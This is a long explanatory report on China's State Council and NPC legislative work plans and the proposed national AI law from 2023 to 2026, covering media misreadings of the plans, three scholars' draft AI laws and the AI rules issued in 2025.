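# China's State Council legislative work plans and the proposed national AI law, 2023–2026

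## How China's legislative plans work, and the AI law's first listings in 2023 and 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Law (人工智能法) is a proposed national law in China. The State Council, the country's cabinet, first named it on 6 June 2023 in its legislative work plan, a yearly list of the laws and regulations it intends to work on. It named the law again in 2024. In 2025 it replaced the name with a general phrase about the "healthy development" of AI, and in 2026 it called for faster "comprehensive legislation" without naming a bill. By November 2026 the State Council had published no draft, although Chinese legal scholars had written unofficial ones, and no AI bill had appeared on the national legislature's agenda.

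In its 2023 plan, the State Council listed the law only as 人工智能法草案 ("draft Artificial Intelligence Law"), with no aims, date or drafting ministry. Within two days, a state newspaper reported that lawmakers would receive the bill before the end of the year. The newspaper had misread the entry, which is easy to do without knowing how the plans work.

### Laws, regulations and ministry rules

In China, laws rank below only the constitution. Only the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, and its Standing Committee can pass them. The full NPC normally meets once a year, so the Standing Committee, its permanent body, does most of the legislating. Administrative regulations, which the State Council issues on its own authority, rank next. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank lower still. The NPC's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023)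 governs how all these bodies make rules, and Article 3 puts legislation under the leadership of the Communist Party.

The ranks matter because a lower rule may not contradict a higher one, and because a ministry cannot reduce people's rights or add to their duties without a basis in a law or a State Council measure. For example, a statute on AI could create a new licence, but a ministry rule could not.

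The AI law would have been China's first national statute on AI, but by June 2023 the ministries had already regulated a good deal of AI through lower-ranking rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and its partner agencies had rules on recommendation algorithms in force from March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media such as deepfakes, from January 2023. In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules for generative AI services, such as chatbots, and the final interim measures took effect on 15 August, ten weeks after the State Council released its plan.

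### The path of a bill

Most bills start in a ministry. According to the State Council's *Circular on Issuing the 2025 Legislative Work Plan* (2025), the drafting ministry does the research, consults widely and sends a draft up for review. It must consult any other ministry whose responsibilities the draft involves. If the draft would create licences, grant tax breaks, require public money or shift powers between departments, the drafting ministry needs the agreement of the offices in charge of those matters.

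The Ministry of Justice then examines the draft. It can send a poor one back to the drafters, and when ministries disagree it is supposed to take the dispute to a higher level before the bill stalls. It can also organise the drafting itself for urgent projects that the Party leadership considers very important. These instructions are not specific to AI, but a general AI law would probably need most of the sign-offs on the list, since it would divide powers among several regulators and could easily include licences and subsidies.

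After the Ministry of Justice has finished, the bill goes to an executive meeting of the State Council for approval. The 2025 prisons bill followed this order. According to He Rong's *Explanation of the Draft Revision of the Prisons Law* (2026), a speech the justice minister gave to the Standing Committee in April 2025, the ministry twice gathered opinions from central bodies, local governments and experts, and rewrote the text several times. The State Council's executive meeting then discussed and passed the bill before the minister presented it to lawmakers.

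A submitted bill still needs a place on the agenda. The Council of Chairpersons, the leadership group of the Standing Committee, proposes the agenda for each session shortly before it opens. It made its decision on 18 August 2026 for the session that opened on 25 August, according to *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) by NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. By default, the Standing Committee reviews a bill at three separate sessions, which typically takes six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer. To pass, a bill needs the votes of more than half of all the committee's members, according to China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026), and the president then promulgates the law.

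So a bill that the State Council submits in December will not usually become law before the following summer, and one that no ministry has finished drafting will take much longer.

### Where the AI law stood in the 2023 plan

The details of the 2023 plan are in its annex, the State Council's *Legislative Projects Specified in the 2023 Work Plan and the Units Responsible for Drafting Them* (2023). The section on bills begins with a numbered submission list of 17 bills that the State Council planned to send to the Standing Committee that year, each with a named drafter. The first is a food security law, assigned to the National Development and Reform Commission and the grain reserves administration. The fifteenth is a revision of the Anti-Money Laundering Law, assigned to the central bank.

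The preparatory list is one long sentence after the seventeenth bill. It contains 34 more bills that the State Council was "preparing to submit" (预备提请), without numbering them or naming their drafters. The State Council set no deadline for any of them. The AI law is twenty-fifth, between a radio and television law and a pharmacists law.

The state-run newspaper Global Times missed the distinction. Two days after the release, its article *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the State Council would submit the bill in 2023. The layout of the annex may help to explain the mistake, because the preparatory bills are listed under the heading for bills that the State Council plans to submit. The only hint that they are separate is the number of bills for submission, 17, given in brackets. The business magazine Caixin read the plan more carefully. Its article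 *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023), published the same evening, reported that the State Council had included "preparing" a draft and that the timeline was unclear. The State Council's (2023) short English summary of the plan also gives the number of bills for submission as 17, but does not mention AI.

The idea of an AI law was older than the 2023 legislative plan, which may be why the entry excited people. Li Zonghui, a legal scholar in Nanjing, told *Global Times* that the idea went back to the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, which had called for an initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethics. The 2023 entry was a real step because the State Council had listed a specific AI law among the bills it was preparing. It had not said who was drafting the law or when the draft would be finished.

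### What became of the other bills in preparation

The later progress of the bills in that sentence suggests how much a preparatory listing means. Some moved quickly. Amendments to the Accounting Law and the Statistics Law, both on the 2023 preparatory list, had their first review in April 2024 (NPC Observer, 2024). The revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law followed the order that the two tiers seem to imply. It was on the preparatory list in 2023 and the submission list in 2024, and it went before lawmakers on 21 December 2024, when Luo Wen, the head of the market regulator, delivered the *Explanation of the Draft Revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025).

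The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law was much slower. In 2023 it was in the same unnumbered sentence as the AI law. By 2025 it was number 11 on the submission list, with the Ministry of Public Security as its drafter. The State Council did not submit it that year and listed it again in 2026. It came before the Standing Committee on 25 August 2026, more than three years after the preparatory listing, as Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. It took this long even though its drafters had published a version for public comment before 2023 and were revising a statute that had been in force since 2004. The AI law had neither a public draft nor an older statute to build on.

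The road traffic bill also regulates AI. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) describes a chapter on self-driving cars. If a car breaks a traffic rule while its autonomous-driving function is on, the manufacturer or importer has to deal with the violation. If the function is off, or the car has only driver assistance, the ordinary rules apply. Lawmakers have taken up this liability question without a general AI law before them.

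Other bills remain on the preparatory list. The Telecommunications Law was listed fifth in 2023 and was still on the list in 2025, in first place.

Comparing the two annexes shows that neither outcome is unusual. Of the 34 preparatory bills of 2023, ten had moved up to the submission list by 2025, counting those that had been slightly renamed. Thirteen were still preparatory. The other eleven were on neither list, in several cases because they had already gone to lawmakers. The AI law was among the eleven because the State Council had replaced its name with a general phrase.

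Even the submission list shows only what the State Council intends to submit. It planned to submit a social assistance law in 2023, with the civil affairs and finance ministries as drafters, and listed the same bill for submission again in 2025 with the same drafters.

### The five-year plan of September 2023

The NPC Standing Committee also publishes a yearly plan and, at the start of each term, a five-year legislative plan, which needs the approval of the Party's central leadership. The plan for 2023 to 2028 came out on 7 September 2023, three months after the State Council listed the AI law in its own plan. NPC Observer (2023) translated the five-year plan in full.

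The plan has three categories. Category I contains 79 bills that are relatively ready and that the responsible bodies plan to submit within the term. Category II contains 51 that need more work and should go to lawmakers when conditions allow. Category III is a paragraph listing topics that still need study, including data ownership and internet governance. The road traffic revision is number 69 in Category I, and the Telecommunications Law is the first entry in Category II. None of the 130 numbered projects is an AI law.

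AI appears instead in a paragraph at the end of Category I, as one of several Party priorities along with national defence, regional development and the law on foreign-related matters. If "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" requires lawmakers to write, change, repeal or interpret laws, or to adopt a decision, the Standing Committee is to schedule the matter for deliberation "at the appropriate time".

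The Standing Committee's 2023 plan moved AI up from Category III, the category for research projects, where the previous five-year plan had placed it. Some accounts wrongly describe AI as a research project under the 2023 plan. NPC Observer takes the paragraph to mean that AI legislation will have the same priority as any other Category I project, but that lawmakers will not necessarily consider an AI law. As a precedent, it cites a similar paragraph on defence and national security in the previous five-year plan, after which the legislature passed a fair number of bills in both fields.

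The precedent is a reason to take the paragraph seriously, but its wording is looser than that of a numbered entry. Unlike the numbered entries, it doesn't name a body that will submit or draft a bill. It also leaves the form of legislation open, so lawmakers could act on it by amending an existing statute or passing a short decision, without ever writing an AI law. NPC Observer found that the previous two legislatures had taken up about 75 per cent of their Category I projects and 25 per cent of those in Category II. Those rates describe titled bills, so they are weak grounds for giving an AI law a 75 per cent chance. Zhao Leji, the chairman of the Standing Committee, called the plan "aspirational and guiding in nature" and open to adjustment.

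### The second listing, May 2024

The two bodies released their plans for 2024 within a day of each other, and they treated AI differently. The Standing Committee's plan came first, on 8 May. It scheduled 39 bills for review and named 23 more as preliminary review projects, the lower tier of its yearly plan. NPC Observer calls these "backup projects" and thought they were unlikely to come up that year. AI was in neither group. The plan mentioned the healthy development of AI only in a sentence on subjects for research, alongside fiscal legislation and internet governance, whereas the five-year plan had not listed AI as a research topic.

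On 9 May the State Council released its own plan, with 21 bills for submission and 30 administrative regulations, according to its *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024). The plan named the draft Artificial Intelligence Law for the second time, again among the bills in preparation. In *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (2024), the patent lawyer Aaron Wininger correctly distinguished the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which the State Council would submit, from the AI law and the Trademark Law revision, which it was only preparing.

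Even so, the American law firm Akin Gump repeated the 2023 error in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), which told clients that the State Council would submit the draft to the Standing Committee in 2024. It added that the draft was not public and directed them to a model law that a group of Chinese legal institutes and universities had published that April.

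## What the scholars' draft AI laws propose

Since 2023, Chinese academics have written three sets of unofficial AI bills, one of which includes the model law that Akin Gump recommended to its clients. Scholars in China sometimes write such drafts when the government announces a new law, hoping that officials will borrow from them. The drafts have no legal force, but because no official text is available, they are the most detailed guide to what a Chinese AI law could contain.

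### Who wrote them

The first scholars' draft was the Model Law, written by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution. Zhou Hui, deputy director of CASS's cyber and information law office, led the group. The group published version 1.0 in August 2023, about two months after the State Council first listed the national AI law, and a minor update three weeks later. Akin Gump noted the update in *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023).

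Version 2.0 came out on 16 April 2024 at a conference that CASS hosted with the Internet Society of China and several universities, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). The drafting group had grown by then. Its members came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Version 3.0, from June 2025, lists 30 drafters.

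A second group published a rival draft on 16 March 2024. Its seven members were Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, five scholars from other universities, and an engineer from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is easy to mistake for a government bill. Its American publisher, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introduced it as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law".

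The third set comes from Zhejiang University, in September and November 2026.

### The Model Law's negative list

DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a translation of version 1.0 organised by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. The draft's main device is a "negative list" (Article 23) of AI products and services that need a permit. All others need only a filing, which means registering some information with the authorities.

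A new regulator, the National AI Office (Article 12), would take the lead in writing and updating the list, which is not in the bill itself. The office would consider how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it or stole it. It would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73).

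The permit requirement covers research and development as well as sale (Article 24), so a company would need permission before it started building a listed system. The applicant must be a legal entity established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen in charge (Article 25), so a foreign developer could not apply in its own name. The regulator has 10 working days for a first check of the papers and 45 days to decide, plus a possible extension of 10 days (Article 27). The holder must apply again if technical improvements or new kinds of users change the risks (Article 29), so a company that updates its model every few weeks could be applying almost continuously.

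Filing is much less demanding. A provider files within 10 working days of launching the service and includes a safety self-assessment (Article 44), so filing doesn't delay the launch.

The drafters also assign duties to developers, who build AI, and providers, who offer it to others. Both must test for security problems before release (Article 33), prevent harmful bias (Article 37) and keep risk records for three years (Article 38). Providers must tell people they are dealing with an AI (Article 35), explain decisions that greatly affect someone (Article 36) and carry out an audit every two years (Article 46). If a system is on the negative list, humans must be able to take over from it at any time (Article 50).

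Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build applications. They must set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, publish a social responsibility report every year, and stop serving developers and providers who seriously break the law.

A developer or provider that has neglected these duties must pay compensation if its AI system causes harm, unless it can prove that it was not at fault (Article 66). This helps victims, who usually can't inspect the system. For serious violations, the regulator could fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 61).

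One chapter is about supporting the industry. It provides for public computing power, shared data, training for specialists and investment funds, and encourages government bodies to try out AI first (Articles 16 to 22). The regulator would also list minor offences that it would not punish (Article 55) and run a "sandbox" in which companies test products under reduced liability (Article 56).

### The March 2024 draft and "critical AI"

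The draft from Zhang's group has no negative list. Under Article 49, a company needs a licence only where another law or State Council regulation already requires one. The stricter duties apply to "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a level of computing power, size and use that the draft does not specify. Other laws could add more types.

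The draft would require developers and providers of critical AI to create a security management unit and name a responsible person (Article 52), assess the risks every year (Article 54) and prepare an emergency plan (Article 56). Providers would also have to register (Article 53). Existing ministries would each supervise AI in their own fields under a national coordination mechanism (Articles 58 and 59), and no new AI agency would be created.

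The biggest difference for AI companies is probably copyright. Version 1.0 of the Model Law only requires them to respect intellectual property. Article 24 of the March draft would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the material's original purpose, does not interfere with its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would also have to mark the source conspicuously, which would be hard to do for a model trained on billions of web pages. AI-generated works could also have copyright, depending on how much the user contributed, and the rights would go to the user by default (Article 36).

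The liability rules make an ordinary provider liable if it has failed in its duties under the law, and a provider of critical AI liable unless it proves that it was not at fault (Article 85). Providers also get a "safe harbour" when a user breaks the law with their service (Article 87). If a rights holder complains, the provider must pass on the complaint and act in time, or share liability for the additional damage. It is also liable if it knew or should have known about the misuse and did nothing.

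Article 77 covers general-purpose AI, defined as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields. Its developers must make it safe through "value alignment and other technical means", assess it regularly and report the results. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-like abilities in every area. Under the article's broad definition, many of today's chatbots would probably count.

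Finally, Article 95 excludes personal use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI from the law altogether.

In *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the Model Law centralised and precautionary, and the March draft flexible and tiered. The description is fair, and it does not come from a rival group, since at least four of the paper's five authors also helped draft Model Law 3.0.

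### One open-weight model under both drafts

Suppose a Chinese company with yearly revenue of 10 billion yuan trains a large general-purpose model and publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model and run it.

| | Model Law 1.0 | March 2024 draft, if the open-source exclusion does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Needed before development starts if the model is on the negative list (Art. 24). Otherwise, a filing within 10 working days of release (Art. 44). | None, unless another law requires it (Art. 49). If officials designate the model as critical AI, registration within 7 working days of the notice (Art. 53). |
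| Assessment | Security test before release (Art. 33), risk management (Art. 38), audit every two years (Art. 46). | Risk assessment before release (Art. 42), yearly if critical (Art. 54), and regular safety assessments as general-purpose AI (Art. 77). |
| Reporting | Security incidents (Art. 34), yearly social responsibility report (Art. 43). | Major incidents (Art. 43), yearly risk assessment if critical (Art. 54), results of safety assessments (Art. 77). |
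| Highest percentage fine | 4% of revenue, or 400 million yuan (Arts. 61 and 63). | 5% of turnover, or 500 million yuan (Art. 82). |

Under the Model Law, whether a company has broken the law depends mostly on whether the regulator puts large models on the list of AI that requires a permit. If it does, a company would break the law by training a large model without a permit, even if it never released the model.

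Article 95 of the March draft excludes "free and open-source AI" from the law, however capable the model is. A company whose release qualifies needs no licence, assessment or report and cannot be fined under the law. But the drafters did not define the term, so a company that publishes its weights but forbids some commercial uses, or also sells access to the model, might not qualify. Article 90 adds to the doubt because it separately protects providers of open-source foundation models from sharing liability for what others build with them. This protection would be unnecessary if Article 95 already excluded all such models.

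The Model Law is also hard to apply to open weights. It would require the company to cut off serious offenders (Article 43) and to suspend a model while a known risk remains unresolved (Article 34). The company can remove the model from its own website, but it can't control copies that people have already downloaded.

Version 1.0 also contains some drafting errors. Article 63, on working without a permit, refers to Article 32, which is about answering questions from the public; the drafters presumably meant Article 24. The general penalties in Article 61 start from Article 34, so they leave out Article 33's pre-release security test.

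### Criticisms and the later versions

A week after version 1.0 appeared, DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published a forum about it, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (Webster, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The contributors were mostly favorable. Qiheng Chen thought the draft divided duties between model developers and the companies that use their models much more clearly than the government's rules on generative AI, which treat them all as service providers. Johanna Costigan preferred the draft to what she called America's "zero-regulation approach".

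Their main complaint was about the negative list. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, who helped edit the translation, found the draft unclear about what the list would include. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology the drafters wanted to protect. This seems to me a fair reading of Article 23, whose criteria would fit a hospital's diagnostic system, a bank's fraud detector or a popular chatbot equally well.

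Shi also doubted that a new agency would end the jurisdictional disputes between regulators, which Chinese commentators compare to nine dragons governing the water. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gave the internet regulator a coordinating role, but several ministries still share privacy supervision. Shi argued that a National AI Office would need its own powers of investigation and enforcement, and that existing agencies would have to give some up. Article 12 only calls for them to cooperate. The March 2024 draft would instead leave the ministries in charge, so the overlap would remain.

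Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, said the draft would burden companies with new filings and security assessments on top of those in data protection law. Chen objected that the draft made no allowance for open-source models, whose developers may be researchers who can't afford continuous compliance work.

The drafters addressed some of this in later versions. In version 2.0 they separated the permit system more clearly from registration, to avoid "excessive compliance burdens" that would unsettle the industry, according to Akin Gump. They also added detail on open source and intellectual property. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists tax incentives and other support for small and medium-sized firms, incentives for open source, protection for whistleblowers and a safe harbour for generative AI. It also proposes checking whether new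 and existing rules still suit the technology. Both revisions kept the negative list without settling what the regulator would put on it.

### The Zhejiang University drafts

Four institutes at or linked to Zhejiang University launched version 1.0 of their draft AI law on 24 September 2026. The team worked on it for almost half a year and cut it from 174 articles to 99, according to Red Star News' *Zhejiang University's Expert Draft AI Law Released* (2026). The team also visited more than 20 companies and exchanged views with ministries. Caixin linked to the draft as the "Zhejiang University version" in November, beneath a report on the government's own plans for AI legislation.

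Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's digital law institute, told Red Star News that the danger of AI comes from a mismatch between a system's ability to act, its reliability and the impact of its task, rather than from powerful machines as such. The draft therefore grades ability to act on four levels, from assisting a person to working autonomously, reliability on another four, and the task's impact on three. A system that can work for hours without help but can't reliably notice when something is wrong should not be given a task on which someone's safety depends, though it might be acceptable for simpler work. The draft bans some applications whatever the task.

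This is more precise than a list of products because it assesses a particular version of a system in a particular use, but it is also harder to carry out. Sun acknowledged that the team still had to work out how to test reliability and how large a gap counts as a mismatch, so the grading now has the vagueness that critics found in the negative list.

The draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance requirements, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms, according to scholars quoted in Caixin's *Zhejiang University's Proposed AI Law Is Out* (2026).

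Version 2.0 followed on 7 November, with proposals on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. Yang Feng (2026) explains them with a food delivery example in *Zhejiang University Releases Version 2.0 of Its Proposed AI Law*. If a user asks an agent only to compare the prices of two restaurants, it is not allowed to order. If an agent orders the wrong dish, the user does not automatically bear the loss, and the order is not automatically void. A court would look at what the user had allowed, what the restaurant could see and where the error arose. For money transfers and other actions that are hard to undo, the draft requires either human confirmation or limits the user has set in advance.

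A user's permission would not give an agent the right to enter another company's platform. But a platform that already opens an interface to its own agent, or to someone else's, could not refuse an agent merely because it belongs to a rival. The company that serves the user directly would have to accept complaints, even if a supplier is at fault. Each company would then pay according to its fault, its control over the process and its part in causing the damage.

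### What officials have done with the drafts

All three groups have some connection to the government, through advisers, a ministry's research academy or meetings with officials, so the people working on the official law probably know these texts. It is not known whether they have used them, and nobody can compare the wording until the State Council publishes a bill. *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, from the legal directory Legal 500, treats the academic proposals as a guide to the possible direction of the law, which is reasonable as long as readers keep in mind that the official law may differ.

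The scholars also disagree. Members of the CASS and March draft groups contributed to a journal symposium, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *The AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility* (2024). The editors noted that most academics now wanted faster legislation, but that its aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute. Even a CASS legal scholar, Zhi Zhenfeng, told *Legal Daily* in July 2026 that rules for separate fields should come before a unified law.

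The history of the Personal Information Protection Law shows that even a scholars' draft requested by the government can go out of date before a law is passed. Graham Webster recounts in the DigiChina forum that a government office asked a team of scholars to work on that law, and they finished a draft in 2005. The project then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that little of the scholars' text is visible in the 2021 statute. The first version of the Model Law is already out of date in one respect, because it has no rules written for agents that spend a user's money, a subject the Zhejiang team took up three years later.

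## 2024–2025: the named draft law leaves the State Council's plan

By the end of 2024 the government had begun its own draft. This became known through the legislature's routine review of bills that delegates to the National People's Congress submit at its annual session. Specialist committees study the bills and report to the Standing Committee at the end of the year. In 2024 a group of delegates proposed an AI law, with particular attention to state secrets and espionage. The committee responsible for education and science replied that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting of such a law and had drawn up a "framework draft", according to *February 2025*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter (Changhao, 2025).

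The ministry has not published this text. The name suggests an outline rather than a finished bill, and the committee promised to urge the drafters to speed up. Other replies in the same batch show that a bill can take a long time to reach lawmakers even after drafting has begun. The environment ministry had completed a full draft of a climate change law, and the defence industry regulator had been drafting a law since 2015, but neither bill had reached lawmakers. The AI law had a better reception than a proposed law on computer chips, which the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, doubted China needed.

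Assigning the AI law to the science ministry may have slowed the drafting. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how influence over AI policy moved between agencies. The science ministry led after 2017. The internet regulator overtook it by writing the rules on algorithms and deepfakes, and the economic planners gained influence from 2023. So the science ministry was weaker than some of the agencies that would have to agree to its draft.

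### Wang Hongyu's speech of July 2024

The best evidence of what legislative officials wanted from the law is a speech Wang Hongyu gave on 11 July 2024 at a conference on internet law in Beijing. Wang directs the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's legal staff. The detailed account of the speech comes from one attendee's notes, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024).

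According to the notes, Wang accepted that AI creates problems of liability, copyright, data protection and ethics, but warned against exaggerating the risks. He argued that too much concern for safety could hold back the technology and cause China to lose its competitive position. He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle, as an example of how early regulation can harm an industry. He also repeated a saying popular in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

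Wang then proposed that officials start by interpreting existing laws to cover AI. His example was whether developers may train large models on copyrighted works, a question that the March 2024 scholars' draft would have settled by statute. For particular uses of AI, the legislature could authorise local governments or the State Council to write rules, as it had for self-driving cars. Where urgent problems were holding back the industry, lawmakers could pass short, targeted laws or amend existing ones.

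A general AI law would then have a fairly small role. Wang wanted it to cover basic questions common to all AI and to fit with the existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Risk categories, qualifications and liability would vary with the use. He also suggested changing the criminal law to deal with serious abuses. The attendee's notes explicitly prioritize only interpreting existing law, so the ranking of the other steps is inferred from the order in which the attendee recorded them.

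It is hard to know how much weight to give the speech. The attendee argued that an official in Wang's position would need the commission's approval to speak, so his views effectively represented the commission's. MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) reported very similar views from Wang that November, including the motto "tolerant, cautious and gradual", but it may have been describing the same speech. The science ministry, not Wang, was in charge of the draft, but his commission would work on any bill that reached the legislature, so the drafters had good reason to listen to him.

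MLex found that companies were making much the same argument. They cited American restrictions on advanced chips and their American rivals' lead, and said existing laws were enough. The attendee at Wang's speech predicted that China would not pass an AI law for at least two or three years, and nearly two and a half years later it had not passed one.

### The wording of the May 2025 plan

The State Council released its 2025 plan on 14 May, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025). The annex has 16 bills on the submission list and 25 on the preparatory list. The AI law, which had been on the preparatory list for two years, is on neither list, and the State Council did not list an AI regulation of its own.

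The only remaining reference is a 14-character sentence in the main text, 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, or "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence". It comes at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, after a trademark bill, a regulation to promote reading and planned rules for protecting traditional villages.

The old entry named a draft law that would go to the Standing Committee, though it was not a firm promise. "Legislative work" is broader and could mean a statute, an amendment to another statute, or a regulation that the State Council issues by itself. The State Council used similar wording for outbound investment in the same plan, also without naming a bill.

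The Standing Committee had used the phrase "healthy development of artificial intelligence" since its five-year plan of September 2023. In its 2024 plan, it put the phrase in the paragraph on preliminary review projects, so AI legislation was in the lower tier, but no law was listed by title. The Standing Committee told the bodies responsible to continue research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review if circumstances allowed.

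The sentence in the 2025 plan is nearly the same. For AI, the main change is that the Standing Committee dropped the verb "study" (研究), which had applied to AI legislation in 2024. This raises the priority of AI legislation slightly at most, because both plans include the instruction to research and draft. China Daily reported that in March 2025 the Standing Committee also told the full legislature it would intensify research on AI legislation.

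The legislature's leaders approved the final version of their 2025 plan on 18 April, 16 days before the date on the State Council's plan. For the first time, the two bodies used the same wording for AI.

### Was the law shelved, postponed or only renamed?

Some commentators concluded that the government had given up on a separate AI law. The legal guide publisher Chambers says legislative work "pivoted" from a standalone law towards promoting healthy development within the existing legal system. In a November update to *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, Werner (2025) saw a "strategic shift" towards regulating AI through the Cybersecurity Law, which lawmakers had just amended.

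The best argument for this reading is that the State Council did not need to remove the entry. Bills can stay on the preparatory list for years, as the Telecommunications Law has, and keeping the AI law there would have had no drawback, so somebody presumably decided to take it off.

But the rest of the plan suggests that the State Council had not decided to abandon the law. It still called for AI legislation, and it told departments to "continue to study" projects that were under study but not in the plan. That instruction is general and may not have been written with AI in mind, but it means that leaving a bill out of the plan does not cancel it. The State Council also built the plan around the July 2024 reform decision, in which, as Singer and Sheehan note, the Party called for a system of AI safety supervision.

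The Cybersecurity Law amendment is also weaker evidence than Werner suggests. The Standing Committee's 2024 plan scheduled the amendment for a first review while the State Council's plan still named the AI law. The Standing Committee's 2024 and 2025 plans also listed AI legislation separately, in the lower tier. Lawmakers were therefore planning the amendment alongside AI legislation rather than as a replacement for it. In May 2026 the State Council called for faster "comprehensive" AI legislation, which suggests it had not dropped the idea a year earlier.

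Others thought the law had been delayed. The day after the plan came out, the consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the "upcoming" law had not moved up the "priority ladder". This is true but slightly understates the change, since the plan no longer listed the law by name. In December, MLex's *China prepares stopgap AI rulebook amid caution over broad legislation* (2025) described a full law as "on hold".

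Singer and Sheehan attribute the delay to a pattern in which Chinese leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, China was behind in AI and its economy was weak, so, they argue, the government put off a comprehensive law and made smaller changes to its existing rules.

This account explains the slow progress of 2023 and 2024 better than it explains the change in May 2025. The State Council named the law twice during the period when the account says it was delaying it. It removed the name a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, when the leadership's confidence was returning. If confidence were the only factor, a stricter approach to AI would have been likely. Singer and Sheehan argue that the economy was still weak, so confidence and the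 economy were pushing policy in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. That could explain the State Council's caution, but it could have explained a new law just as well.

A third possibility is that the State Council simply adopted the legislature's wording while the science ministry kept drafting the law. The committee's 2024 reply to the delegates supports this. The committee answered a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Law" by citing the "healthy development" entries in the Standing Committee's plans, and then reported that the ministry was drafting the law. It evidently saw no conflict between the general phrase and a specific bill.

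Werner's original article, from June 2025, also described the AI law that delegates were proposing that year as already listed in the Standing Committee's plan, but the plan contains only the general phrase. The delegates wanted four risk categories, from prohibited practices down to low-risk systems, along with public funding, ethical assessments and liability rules. The categories closely resemble those in the European Union's AI Act, and MLex had reported that Chinese regulators were reluctant to copy that act in full. *Legal Daily* put the delegates' proposals on its front page on 17 June, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law*, so proposing a separate law was still publicly acceptable a month after the State Council had stopped naming it.

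However, a change of wording alone does not explain the timing, because the Standing Committee was already using the general phrase in 2024, when the State Council still named the law. There is no public evidence that drafting continued after 2024. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news about the AI law in the committees' reports at the end of 2025.

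I think the State Council most likely postponed the law. Drafting could have continued, since a ministry can keep working on a bill that nobody is in a hurry to submit. If the State Council had abandoned the law, it would have had to change its mind in 2025 and again in 2026 without announcing either decision.

### What the government did instead in 2025

The government kept regulating AI during 2025, mostly by the routes that Wang had recommended or by ministry rules.

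In March, regulators adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content. The rules took effect on 1 September and provide for visible labels, such as a notice that AI made a picture, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Barbara Li, a lawyer writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that chatbots, AI writing tools, synthetic voices and face-swapping services need visible labels. Hidden labels are enough for some other content.

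Online platforms must also alert users when they detect or suspect that a post is AI-generated, even if the person who posted it did not disclose it. Companies that break the rules risk investigations, fines, suspension and the loss of their business permits. In severe cases they could also face criminal liability under the existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The labelling rules show how far ministries could go without an AI law by relying on older statutes for the heaviest penalties.

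In August, the industry and science ministries, the internet regulator and other agencies published draft rules on AI ethics for comment. An internal committee or an outside service centre would have to review the ethics of AI projects that could affect matters such as health, safety, reputation or public order. Regulators were also preparing a list of high-risk activities, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, that would need a second review by experts. The list looks a little like the Model Law's negative list, but activities on it would need an ethics review instead of a permit.

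A few days later, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), dated 21 August. It is a plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

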